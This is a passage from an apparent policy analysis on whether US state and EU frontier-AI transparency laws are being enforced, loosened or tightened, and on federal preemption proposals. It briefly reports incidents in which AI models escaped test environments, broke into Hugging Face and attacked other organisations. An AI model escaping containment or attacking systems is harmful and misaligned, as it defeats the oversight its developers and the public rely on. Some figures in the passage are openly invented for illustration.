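States did not need a transparency law to respond to the hack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state, which has no such law, was joining the group of 15 states. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), the group told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, "based on facts already in the public record". The letter came before California opened its formal investigation. This favours the no-effect explanation, because officials with and without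 a transparency law reacted to the same event in much the same way.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, also examined possible unfair or deceptive practices using existing powers, which do not depend on a law on frontier AI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas, which reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The subpoenas and demands for testimony are evidence of serious interest, but they are not accusations of a violation.

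A transparency law can still help in a case under older law. Breaking a published safety promise may amount to deceiving customers, so laws that require safety frameworks give consumer protection lawyers more promises to check. To credit SB 53 with this, an observer would need to find a complaint that relies on a statement the company made only because SB 53 required it. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework and made other public safety assurances well before the law took effect, so its case is unlikely to provide that evidence.

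Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A formal request for documents belongs with subpoenas on the scale. An order to reduce a risk would rank close to a court-ordered change, although the Commission would issue it without a court. The Commission can request documents without announcing it, so a lack of public cases in the first months would be weak evidence of inaction.

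### What silence can mean

Bonta's office does not confirm or deny investigations, so it could have examined GPT-5.3-Codex for months without anyone outside knowing. Penalties are easier to track because collecting one requires a lawsuit, which would normally leave a public record.

If there really is no enforcement, there are three obvious explanations, and each can be tested.

**Companies may be complying.** The best test is for someone independent to compare a company's commitments with its records, which Illinois's audits will start doing in 2028. Before then, the attorney general's annual summaries of employees' disclosures will offer some evidence. If auditors find few breaches and well-placed employees report few, compliance would be a good explanation for the lack of cases. But few employee reports would show little if employees didn't know about the reporting channel or were afraid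 to use it.

**The duties may be too weak to break.** A reader can test this by marking each commitment in a framework that states both a trigger and a required action, such as adding a particular safeguard once a model passes a particular test, and then asking whether anyone could prove a breach. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance. By her account, it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed policy remained voluntary. The Midas Project has an interest in making the law look weak, but readers can check its description against the document. If most frameworks contain few commitments that a company could break, even ten years without a lawsuit would be almost no evidence about safety.

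**The enforcer may lack staff or facts.** The simplest test is what the same office does under other laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Hirst and Hossain) reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", and *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (The Star, 2026) reported that he was still building up expertise in February 2026. A shortage of specialists could therefore help explain why he took no visible action over GPT-5.3-Codex that month. That explanation was less convincing by autumn, because Bonta called the scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority" on the day he served the subpoena (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*), and the November complaint lists eight of his lawyers. A shortage of facts is more plausible,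 since SB 53 gives him no right to read unredacted frameworks and he says OpenAI withheld information even under subpoena.

An enforcer may also be waiting for a strong first case. The Institute for Law & AI describes a lawsuit in which xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law on disclosing AI training data, on free speech grounds before the state had enforced it. Companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. If Bonta expects such a challenge to SB 53, he has good reason not to start with a case about a framework whose wording is in dispute. A first case over a plain breach, such as a company never publishing a framework, would fit this explanation.

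California's record in 2026 points more towards narrow duties, limited remedies and missing facts than towards an unwilling enforcer, but it can't show that companies complied. New laws often go more than a year before a first case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a year without a lawsuit is 95% if companies are complying and 85% if they are breaking the law in ways that are hard to detect. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.1, so a year without a lawsuit would be only weak evidence of compliance.

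### When enforcement supports each prediction

Enforcement supports the stepping-stone prediction if it exposes a gap that legislators then fill. Suppose Bonta sued over GPT-5.3-Codex under SB 53 and lost because a judge found OpenAI's framework too vague to enforce. If the Legislature responded by requiring developers to state exactly which safeguards apply at each risk level, the defeat would have led to a better rule. A victory might not prompt any new rule. The current suit could have a similar effect to the defeat if legislators cited OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas when giving the attorney general access to unredacted records. SB 53 would be only partly responsible for that change, because older laws made the investigation possible.

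The ratchet prediction gains support if officials stretch duties beyond the law's text and the new reading becomes permanent. For example, a penalty for a framework that was honest and complete but less strict than a competitor's would enforce a duty the Legislature never wrote. One such claim might just be an ambitious lawyer taking a chance. It would look much more like a ratchet if officials won several without evidence that the companies' practices were dangerous, and legislators then wrote the wider reading into law. The November suit is a poor example because Bonta is using public nuisance, a broad legal tool, to respond to a real attack and to dozens of losses of control that he says OpenAI admitted.

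Small settlements that close a matter would support the substitution prediction. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion. The same share of $500,000 would be about 70 cents. Multiple violations could make the total larger, but the amount matters less than what happens afterwards. If OpenAI paid a small sum, the details of its 80 incidents stayed secret, and former supporters of stronger rules said the state had dealt with the problem, the settlement would have taken the place of a stronger law. An equally small settlement that made OpenAI publish those details would give legislators information they could use in drafting a stronger law.

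## Measuring whether agency powers grow and whether they shrink

A transparency law's requirements can grow without a new bill. New York's AI oversight office, for example, can add reporting duties by writing a rule. An observer who counted only bills would miss this, so it is worth tracking agencies' powers too.

An observer also has to look for powers that shrink. In a ratchet, rules tighten easily and rarely loosen, and a list of tightenings can't show that loosening is rare. Since August 2025, New York, Colorado and the European Union have all delayed or cut back AI rules.

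### Six measures

For each agency, an observer can record six things once a year:

- Rulemaking power: whether the agency can create duties that companies must obey, and how many such rules it has adopted.
- Staff and budget: how many posts it has filled, how many of those people have technical expertise, and who pays for them.
- Firms covered: how many there are and how large. With fixed thresholds, this number can rise as companies grow, without anyone deciding that it should.
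- Types of risk: whether the agency deals only with catastrophes or also with matters such as privacy and fraud.
- Access to documents: what companies must send, what the agency can demand, and who else may see it.
- Power to order changes: whether it can make a company fix or withdraw a model, or can only fine it.

Each power needs two dates, when the agency received it and when the agency first used it, because many powers go unused for years.

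The two state agencies that receive developers' reports differ mainly in the first two measures:

| Measure | New York's oversight office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Can write rules, including new reporting and publishing duties | No general power, but can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's |
| Staff and budget | Developers pay the costs | Developers pay no fee |
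| Firms covered | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Types of risk | Catastrophic risk | The same |
| Documents | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | The same |
| Power to order changes | None over models, but can fine companies that don't register | None |

### New York's office

New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department's authority now covers large AI developers outside the financial sector.

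DIGIT's most important power is to make rules. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, lets the office adopt the rules it needs to carry out the law. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident or a duty to send it frontier AI frameworks. California's agency has no comparable power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to ask OpenAI how long it took to notice an escape, but nothing in the text suggests that it could make OpenAI stop the tests.

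The office's funding also makes it easier to expand. Large frontier developers must cover its direct and indirect costs in proportionate shares, so legislators have less reason to resist hiring that need not cost taxpayers anything. The developers have more reason to object, because there are so few of them that each would pay a noticeable part of the bill. *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul announced preparations for enforcement in September 2026, she did not say how much developers would pay.

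Developers must also register. Under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying its share. This resembles a licence, except that the section gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete filing. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so from 2027 anyone can count them.

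So far, the office has used few of its powers. In September, Spangler (2026) reported that its first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff from the department were already working on the law, and the department's acting superintendent said they were building a process for examining companies' frameworks. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

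The rest has yet to happen. The fines and incident reports can't begin before January 2027, and the first annual report is not due until January 2028. That report must contain anonymous information about incidents and may recommend changes that loosen or tighten the law, as the yearly advice in California may.

### Growth with and without a vote

An observer should record whether legislators voted for each new power or the agency created it itself. A vote leaves a public record of who wanted the change and why. An agency can also expand its powers by adopting rules, interpreting old rules more broadly or reassigning staff, and the reasons for those changes can be much harder to find.

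The clearest proposal to expand agency powers by legislative vote is the RAISE Act 2.0, which State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October 2026. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes changes to most of the six measures. DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. Companies would have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they had automated. The bill would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

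The sponsors proposed all this two months before the original act was due to take effect, so they can't have learned from anything developers disclosed under it. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that the reasons were public awareness, the year's incidents and the lack of federal policy. The timing and these reasons best fit the no-effect explanation. They don't fit a ratchet very well, because the sponsors had plenty of new evidence of danger and a ratchet would work without any.

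An agency in New York is already growing without a vote. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit adds staff to exercise powers that James already had or will have in January. It will also develop policy proposals, so its staff may ask for the next law. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting residents' safety and privacy, which is wider than catastrophic risk.

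Agencies can also give an existing rule new uses. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported that a top New York regulator had told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model may require them to update their risk assessments. The regulator was applying an existing duty, which fell on the users of AI instead of its developers. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that the state use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. New York's act allows DIGIT to pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's law provides for forwarding only the incident reports.

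Agencies can also loosen rules without a vote. New York requires developers to send summaries of internal-use risk every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking for a less frequent one. If DIGIT agreed to annual summaries, it would receive three quarters fewer of them, and it might never announce the decision. An observer would have to ask for the agreed schedules as well as read the new rules.

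California gives agencies fewer ways to add duties. Its Department of Technology can only advise on the definitions in SB 53, and the Legislature has to vote to change them. The recommendations that Newsom's administration announced in November 2026 also need legislation.

The Office of Emergency Services can still influence how much the law covers by interpreting it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the office could have argued that the incident was reportable, but it chose a narrower reading of the law. An agency trying to expand its powers would probably have chosen the broader one. This is modest evidence against a ratchet driven by agencies, though an office with few specialists might have chosen the narrower reading just to avoid extra work.

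New York and California will be useful to compare from 2027 because their laws have nearly the same definitions and cover nearly the same companies, but only New York's agency has broad rulemaking power. If New York's reporting duties multiplied while California's stayed the same, and officials in both states were reading similar reports, the rulemaking power would be a likely cause. If both states added the same duties after the same incident, the rulemaking power would matter much less.

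### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

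Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares the versions. The main differences are:

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or distilled from such a model | Over 10^26 operations | Same as amended |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $5 million in computing cost on one frontier model and $100 million in total | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as amended |
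| Harm that counts | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Same as amended |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
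| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | Removed | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours |
| Oversight | Homeland security and emergency services | New office with rules and fees | Office of Emergency Services |

"Distilled" in the first row refers to training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

The cuts turned the act into a transparency law like California's. They removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which was the only provision that could have stopped a company from doing something dangerous after honestly describing the danger. They also removed the annual audit, the main check on whether companies kept their promises.

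But the same amendment tightened other duties by introducing transparency reports for new models, regular summaries of internal-use risk, the 24-hour deadline, and registration with fees. It also moved oversight from a body that mainly received documents to an office that can write rules. In 2025, Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had objected that the bill took power from the legislature by letting the attorney general decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The amendment removed that discretion, but DIGIT's rulemaking power raises a similar concern about a different part of the executive.

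It is debatable whether New York really loosened anything, because the stricter version was nominally in force for little more than a week. The December text was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or about 19 March, and Hochul signed the amendment eight days later. Those involved already knew in December that the original wouldn't last, since the sponsors' press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described the fee-funded office and the $3 million maximum, neither of which was in the text Hochul had just signed.

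The amendment greatly loosened the bill that legislators passed in June 2025, but it didn't loosen any rules that companies had to follow, because New York had no such rules before. An observer has to choose either the bill or the rules in force as a baseline and keep to it. Otherwise, someone could ignore the audit when New York dropped it and then count the examiners in the RAISE Act 2.0 as an escalation, although they would partly restore what the state gave up in March. The limits on computing power would be new under either baseline.

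The narrowing is also only weak evidence against a ratchet, because rules are easiest to change before an agency has hired people to enforce them and companies have paid to comply with them. The repeal of a duty already in force would be stronger evidence. Only one of the three state laws, California's, was in force during 2026, and nobody appears to have removed a duty from it.

### Delays in Colorado and the European Union

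Colorado has gone further than New York. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending, and was due to start on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, legislators delayed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps duties to notify people about automated decisions but drops the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination.

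The European Union's changes to its AI Act have mostly been delays. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. On 7 May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay most of these rules by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. They did not change the main rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce those rules in August 2026, as scheduled.

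Legislators retreated on AI rules in both cases, which counts against the idea that AI regulation as a whole only ever tightens. The cases are weaker evidence about transparency laws for frontier developers, because both retreats concerned detailed rules for very large numbers of businesses, many of which had never considered themselves AI companies and could complain to their local representatives. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover a handful of companies, some of which have asked for more regulation. The part of the EU's act most similar to SB 53 is also the part that went ahead on time.

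A delay also loosens rules less than a repeal does. If the EU's rules start in December 2027 as agreed, companies will have gained only 16 months. But a delay can lead to further changes, as in Colorado, where legislators used the extra time to write a different law.

### A simple index

To compare tightening with loosening, an observer can add up the events and give each a weight for the number of firms it affects:

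index = (sum of firms affected by each tightening) − (sum of firms affected by each loosening)

A positive result means that tightening dominated. Only completed changes should count, because legislators propose far more than they pass. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) notes that legislators across the country have introduced many AI bills but enacted few, and that those few have limited reach.

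The table applies the index to six changes to existing laws or to the model they set. It treats the EU's May agreement as completed and New York's amendment as a single loosening, measured against the bill as passed. It leaves out California's two 2026 laws on auditing, which put no new duties on developers. The numbers of firms are invented, except for five, which is roughly how many companies SB 53 covered in September 2025.

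| Change | Direction | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado delays its act, August 2025 | Loosening | 1,000 |
| New York narrows the RAISE Act, March 2026 | Loosening | 5 |
| Colorado replaces its act, May 2026 | Loosening | 1,000 |
| EU negotiators delay high-risk rules, May 2026 | Loosening | 10,000 |
| Illinois requires audits, July 2026 | Tightening | 5 |
| New York's attorney general creates an AI unit, November 2026 | Tightening | 5 |

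The tightenings add up to 10 and the loosenings to 12,005, so the index is −11,995. Almost all of that comes from one European delay, so it is not good evidence of a collapse of AI regulation.

Other reasonable choices give very different results. If every event counts as 1, whatever the number of firms, the index is 2 − 4 = −2. If the observer includes only rules for frontier developers and weights them by firms, the index is 10 − 5 = +5, a net tightening.

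Counting each part of New York's amendment separately changes the index again, to 0. Seven parts eased the law: no audit, no release ban, lower penalties, no special protection for employees, a later start, the option of following a federal reporting rule, and what Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as narrower coverage. Five tightened it: transparency reports, internal-use summaries, the 24-hour deadline, registration with fees, and the office with its rulemaking power. The new definition of harm is hard to classify because it lowers the number of victims but requires a single incident. Adding Illinois's audits and the attorney general's unit brings the tightenings for frontier developers to seven, equal to the number of loosenings.

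None of these weights is obviously right. Counting firms gives Google the same weight as a small Denver landlord who screens tenants with software, and counting provisions equates a ban on releasing dangerous models with a 24-hour deadline, though any developer would prefer the deadline. For judging transparency laws, the best choice is probably to include only frontier rules and rate each change from 1 to 3 by how much it alters what companies must do. The observer should fix the ratings before adding them up, and should also publish the total under at least one other weighting. If the total's sign depends on the weighting, as it does here, the index doesn't establish a direction of change.

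Even a well-weighted index measures only the net direction of change, and a law can tighten on net without a ratchet. Suppose that over five years legislators pass 4 of 40 bills to tighten a law and 1 of 2 bills to loosen it. The unweighted index is +3, but the pass rate was 50% for loosening bills and only 10% for tightening bills. Low demand for loosening would explain this result better than a ratchet would. Pass rates can also mislead, because sponsors may introduce a loosening bill only when they already have the votes.

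Whether the evidence justified tighter rules matters even more. During 2026, AI models repeatedly escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, so a legislature would have tightened its rules whether it was responding sensibly to evidence or caught in a ratchet. An observer should therefore keep a separate count for periods when the evidence was reassuring or officials had reported that a duty was useless. For transparency laws in force, that count was zero in early December 2026 because no such period had yet occurred.

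## Detecting when existing rules block stronger ones

A modest law can hold back a stronger one by tiring legislators, which an observer can look for by counting bills. It can also give opponents an existing law to cite as a reason against a new one, and an observer can record who uses that argument. It can also become a federal rule that overrides state laws, which an observer can look for by comparing the legal texts.

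An existing rule may also delay a stronger one rather than block it entirely. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate concerns Newsom's veto, which came a year before SB 53 existed, but a modest law could cause a similar delay. Observers should therefore record whether and when each stronger rule passes.

### Legislative fatigue

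Four numbers, recorded for each state and each legislative session, would show whether legislators are tiring of the subject:

- how many frontier-safety bills legislators introduce
- how many of these a committee hears or votes on
- how many become law
- what share of the last session's sponsors, among those still in office, sponsor another one

A frontier-safety bill here is one whose main purpose is to prevent severe harm from the most advanced models. This excludes bills about deepfakes, hiring software or children's chatbots. Coders should classify a bill by its latest version and count it once, even if it carries over into a second year.

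The fourth number excludes people who have left office because they may not have lost interest in the subject. Scott Wiener is going to Congress, so his absence from California's bills in 2027 won't be evidence of fatigue. His departure could still reduce the number of bills if nobody replaces him, so departures are worth counting separately. A second legislator taking up the subject is evidence against fatigue, as in New York, where Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the state's first AI safety bill and Jordan Wright is the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act 2.0.

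Most published counts are too broad to help. Thierer's figure of more than 1,000 pending bills in September 2025 covered AI of every kind. So did the "dozens" of bills in Congress that *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported a year later. Enacted laws are few enough to count by hand. The federal row below relies on the January and August editions of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list. Both editions show one enacted law.

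| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier-safety laws signed | 2 (California, New York) | 2 (New York's amendment, Illinois) |
| California laws on AI auditing with no new duties for developers | 0 | 2 |
| Federal AI laws enacted | 1 (the TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images) | 0 by early August |

State legislators were about as productive in the year after SB 53 as in the year it passed, so there is no sign of fatigue yet. This is weak evidence, because 2026 was full of incidents that would have revived almost any legislature's interest. A year with few incidents would be a much better test.

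Researchers who count enacted laws also need to record what each law does. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Virginia enacted a bill in 2026 that orders a study of independent verification of AI. Earlier versions would have created a licensing system for the verifiers. Someone who looked only at the total would count this as progress, although the stronger proposal had failed. But Virginia had no frontier transparency law, so such a law can't have blocked the licensing proposal.

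If bill introductions fall, the next step is to compare states that have a transparency law with similar states that don't. In an invented example, introductions fall by 60% (from 10 to 4) in states with a law and by 20% (from 10 to 8) in states without one. The existing laws could plausibly explain at most the difference, 40 percentage points.

Even that difference could have an innocent cause. Reassuring reports may have convinced legislators that the matter is settled. If so, committees would probably still hold oversight hearings and ask about the reports, as California's Assembly did in October 2026, whereas committees that had tired of the issue would stop asking.

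State legislators may also be waiting for Congress to act. If so, the bills' sponsors would probably say so, and the bills should come back if the federal effort fails. Legislators may also have dropped bills under pressure from Washington. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state rules, and direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. If bills disappeared mainly from Republican-led states, that pressure would be a better explanation than fatigue. It would also make the comparison above unreliable, because the states without a transparency law would be the ones under the most pressure.

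Other AI topics compete for the same hearing time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to amend and vote on bills before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The cancellation would lower a count of hearings for a reason unrelated to SB 53.

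### "We already have a law"

In September 2026, Mission Local asked Newsom's office about critics who thought the Hugging Face hack showed that his veto of SB 1047 was a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

The first part of Gallegos's reply fits the substitution prediction that politicians will use a modest law to deflect criticism about a stronger one, but the second part treats the modest law as something to build on. She was also defending an old decision, not giving SB 53 as a reason to reject a new bill, and two months later the administration recommended wider incident reporting. Her reply is therefore very weak evidence of substitution.

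A reader who collects many such statements can sort them by the argument the speaker makes:

| Code | Argument | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough | The existing law already deals with the problem | The first part of Gallegos's reply |
| Update | The existing law is a base for stronger rules | The second part, and OpenAI's request in August 2026 |
| Consistency | The proposal would depart from existing rules | Jeremy Kudon's appeal to a framework shared by three states |
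| Wrong level | Another government should act | Representative Ro Khanna's preference for federal rules |
| Other fault | The proposal is flawed for reasons unrelated to existing law | Trade groups' complaint that AI auditing hardly exists as a profession |

Only the "enough" code directly supports the substitution prediction. The "consistency" code partly supports it, because that argument turns a modest law into a standard that others shouldn't exceed. A statement with two arguments should get two codes.

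In August 2024, Khanna was one of eight California members of Congress who urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". After the hack, he and Representative Zoe Lofgren told Mission Local that they didn't regret doing so. Khanna said that federal regulation would be better and that he had been calling for an AI Safety Institute with regulatory powers. He still opposed the state bill, but he didn't cite SB 53 as a reason, so coding his answer as "enough" would be wrong.

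A veto message is the best evidence of whether an existing law blocked a stronger one, because the governor has the power to stop the bill and must give reasons in writing. Newsom's 2024 message, which objected to judging models by size, is a useful baseline because California had no frontier law at the time. If a future governor vetoed a similar bill with the same objection and mentioned SB 53 only in passing, SB 53 probably made little difference. It probably made a large difference if it were the only reason given.

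Coders should link each remark made at a hearing to the speaker's later vote, since legislators often object to bills they then support. Lobbying letters are the weakest evidence, because long-standing opponents of regulation can cite SB 53 without having changed their position. The letters are still worth keeping, because a legislator who repeats a phrase from one shows where the argument came from.

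The measure is the share of failed stronger bills for which someone whose vote or signature mattered said that existing law was enough. A second count should include only speakers who had previously supported stronger rules. If ten such bills fail and decision-makers use the argument against six, the first measure is 60%, which looks like large-scale substitution. But if only one of those decision-makers had ever backed a stronger rule, the second count is one, the single case in which SB 53 may have changed someone's mind.

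### Federal proposals and what they would override

A federal law can set a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which overrides them. For each proposal, an observer should record the duties it adds, the state rules it overrides, and when each duty and override starts and ends.

The 2025 proposals offered very little in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The moratorium the Senate rejected would have blocked most of these laws, originally for ten years. FYI's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) describes a September 2025 House bill that paired a temporary moratorium with a demand for a federal action plan. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" that November. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argued that the president's support would not be enough and that preemption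 needed a deal between the parties. Since then, the duties that federal sponsors offer in return for preemption have grown considerably.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the **Great American AI Act**, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office describes frameworks, model reports and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, all much like California's. The draft would also create licensed independent verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one to check that they followed their frameworks and to judge whether those frameworks were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum says the first check would come within a year of enactment, with further checks every six months.

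In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. The sponsors' summary calls this "federalization", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* found no distinction in the text between federalization and preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor of state law into a federal ceiling.

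It is unclear how many state laws the draft would have overridden. In *Congress Should Do Something*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as its wording. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court treated a California ban on selling certain pig meat as a command to slaughterhouses that federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the override by presenting a rule about training as a rule about sales. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly cover a Texas law against developing AI for child sexual abuse material and California's law on disclosing training data, and might cover state laws on children's chatbots.

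**The FRONTIER Act.** The same sponsors introduced the frontier part of their draft as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, after seven weeks of comments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes three groups of developers. All developers above 10^26 training operations would have to publish model reports and report incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish frameworks and have their compliance audited every year. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed verifier to assess continually whether they were reducing catastrophic risk enough.

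The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only by finding again that the risk existed.

Its override is narrower than the draft's. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets, so the word "new" apparently doesn't exempt laws already in force. The summary mentions no end date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit.

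Stan, relaying a Reuters report from September 2026, describes a Senate draft by Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care requiring companies with the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. No state law imposes such a duty or allows such a block. The draft would override state AI laws, though how many depends on wording the senators had not published. They were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

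The phrase "duty of care" doesn't by itself show how strong a bill is, because the duty can cover very different harms. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Marsha Blackburn's office, summarises an earlier Senate proposal in which the duty concerns foreseeable harm to an AI platform's users, a much wider category than catastrophe.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that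 provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

| Proposal | Main additions to state law | What it overrides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed verifiers who judge adequacy, federal rulemaking | State laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its frontier sections in July |
| FRONTIER Act | The same for the largest developers, plus emergency orders | State transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier risk | Sent to two House committees in July; revised summary in November |
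| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block releases | State AI laws, extent unclear | Under negotiation in September without a published text |
| Anthropic's bill | Power to block a model through a court | Some state laws | Leaked in October; wording on state law under revision |

By early December 2026, none of the four appeared to have become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 after its referral to committee on 23 July. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow. The most important thing to check in any new text is whether states may keep stricter rules. If they may, the federal law sets a minimum and does not block stronger state rules. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them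 under new leadership.

### The voluntary federal review

A voluntary programme can also substitute for stronger rules, because officials can say the government is already testing models. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting certain frontier developers to share models with the government before release. The National Security Agency leads the programme, which assesses dangers such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

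The order did not stop the administration from going further. On 12 June, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He considers it a sudden licensing system that gave the company no process to defend itself, and the strongest reason for Congress to legislate. Work on binding rules also continued despite the voluntary review. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft days after the order, and senators were discussing a power to block models three months later.

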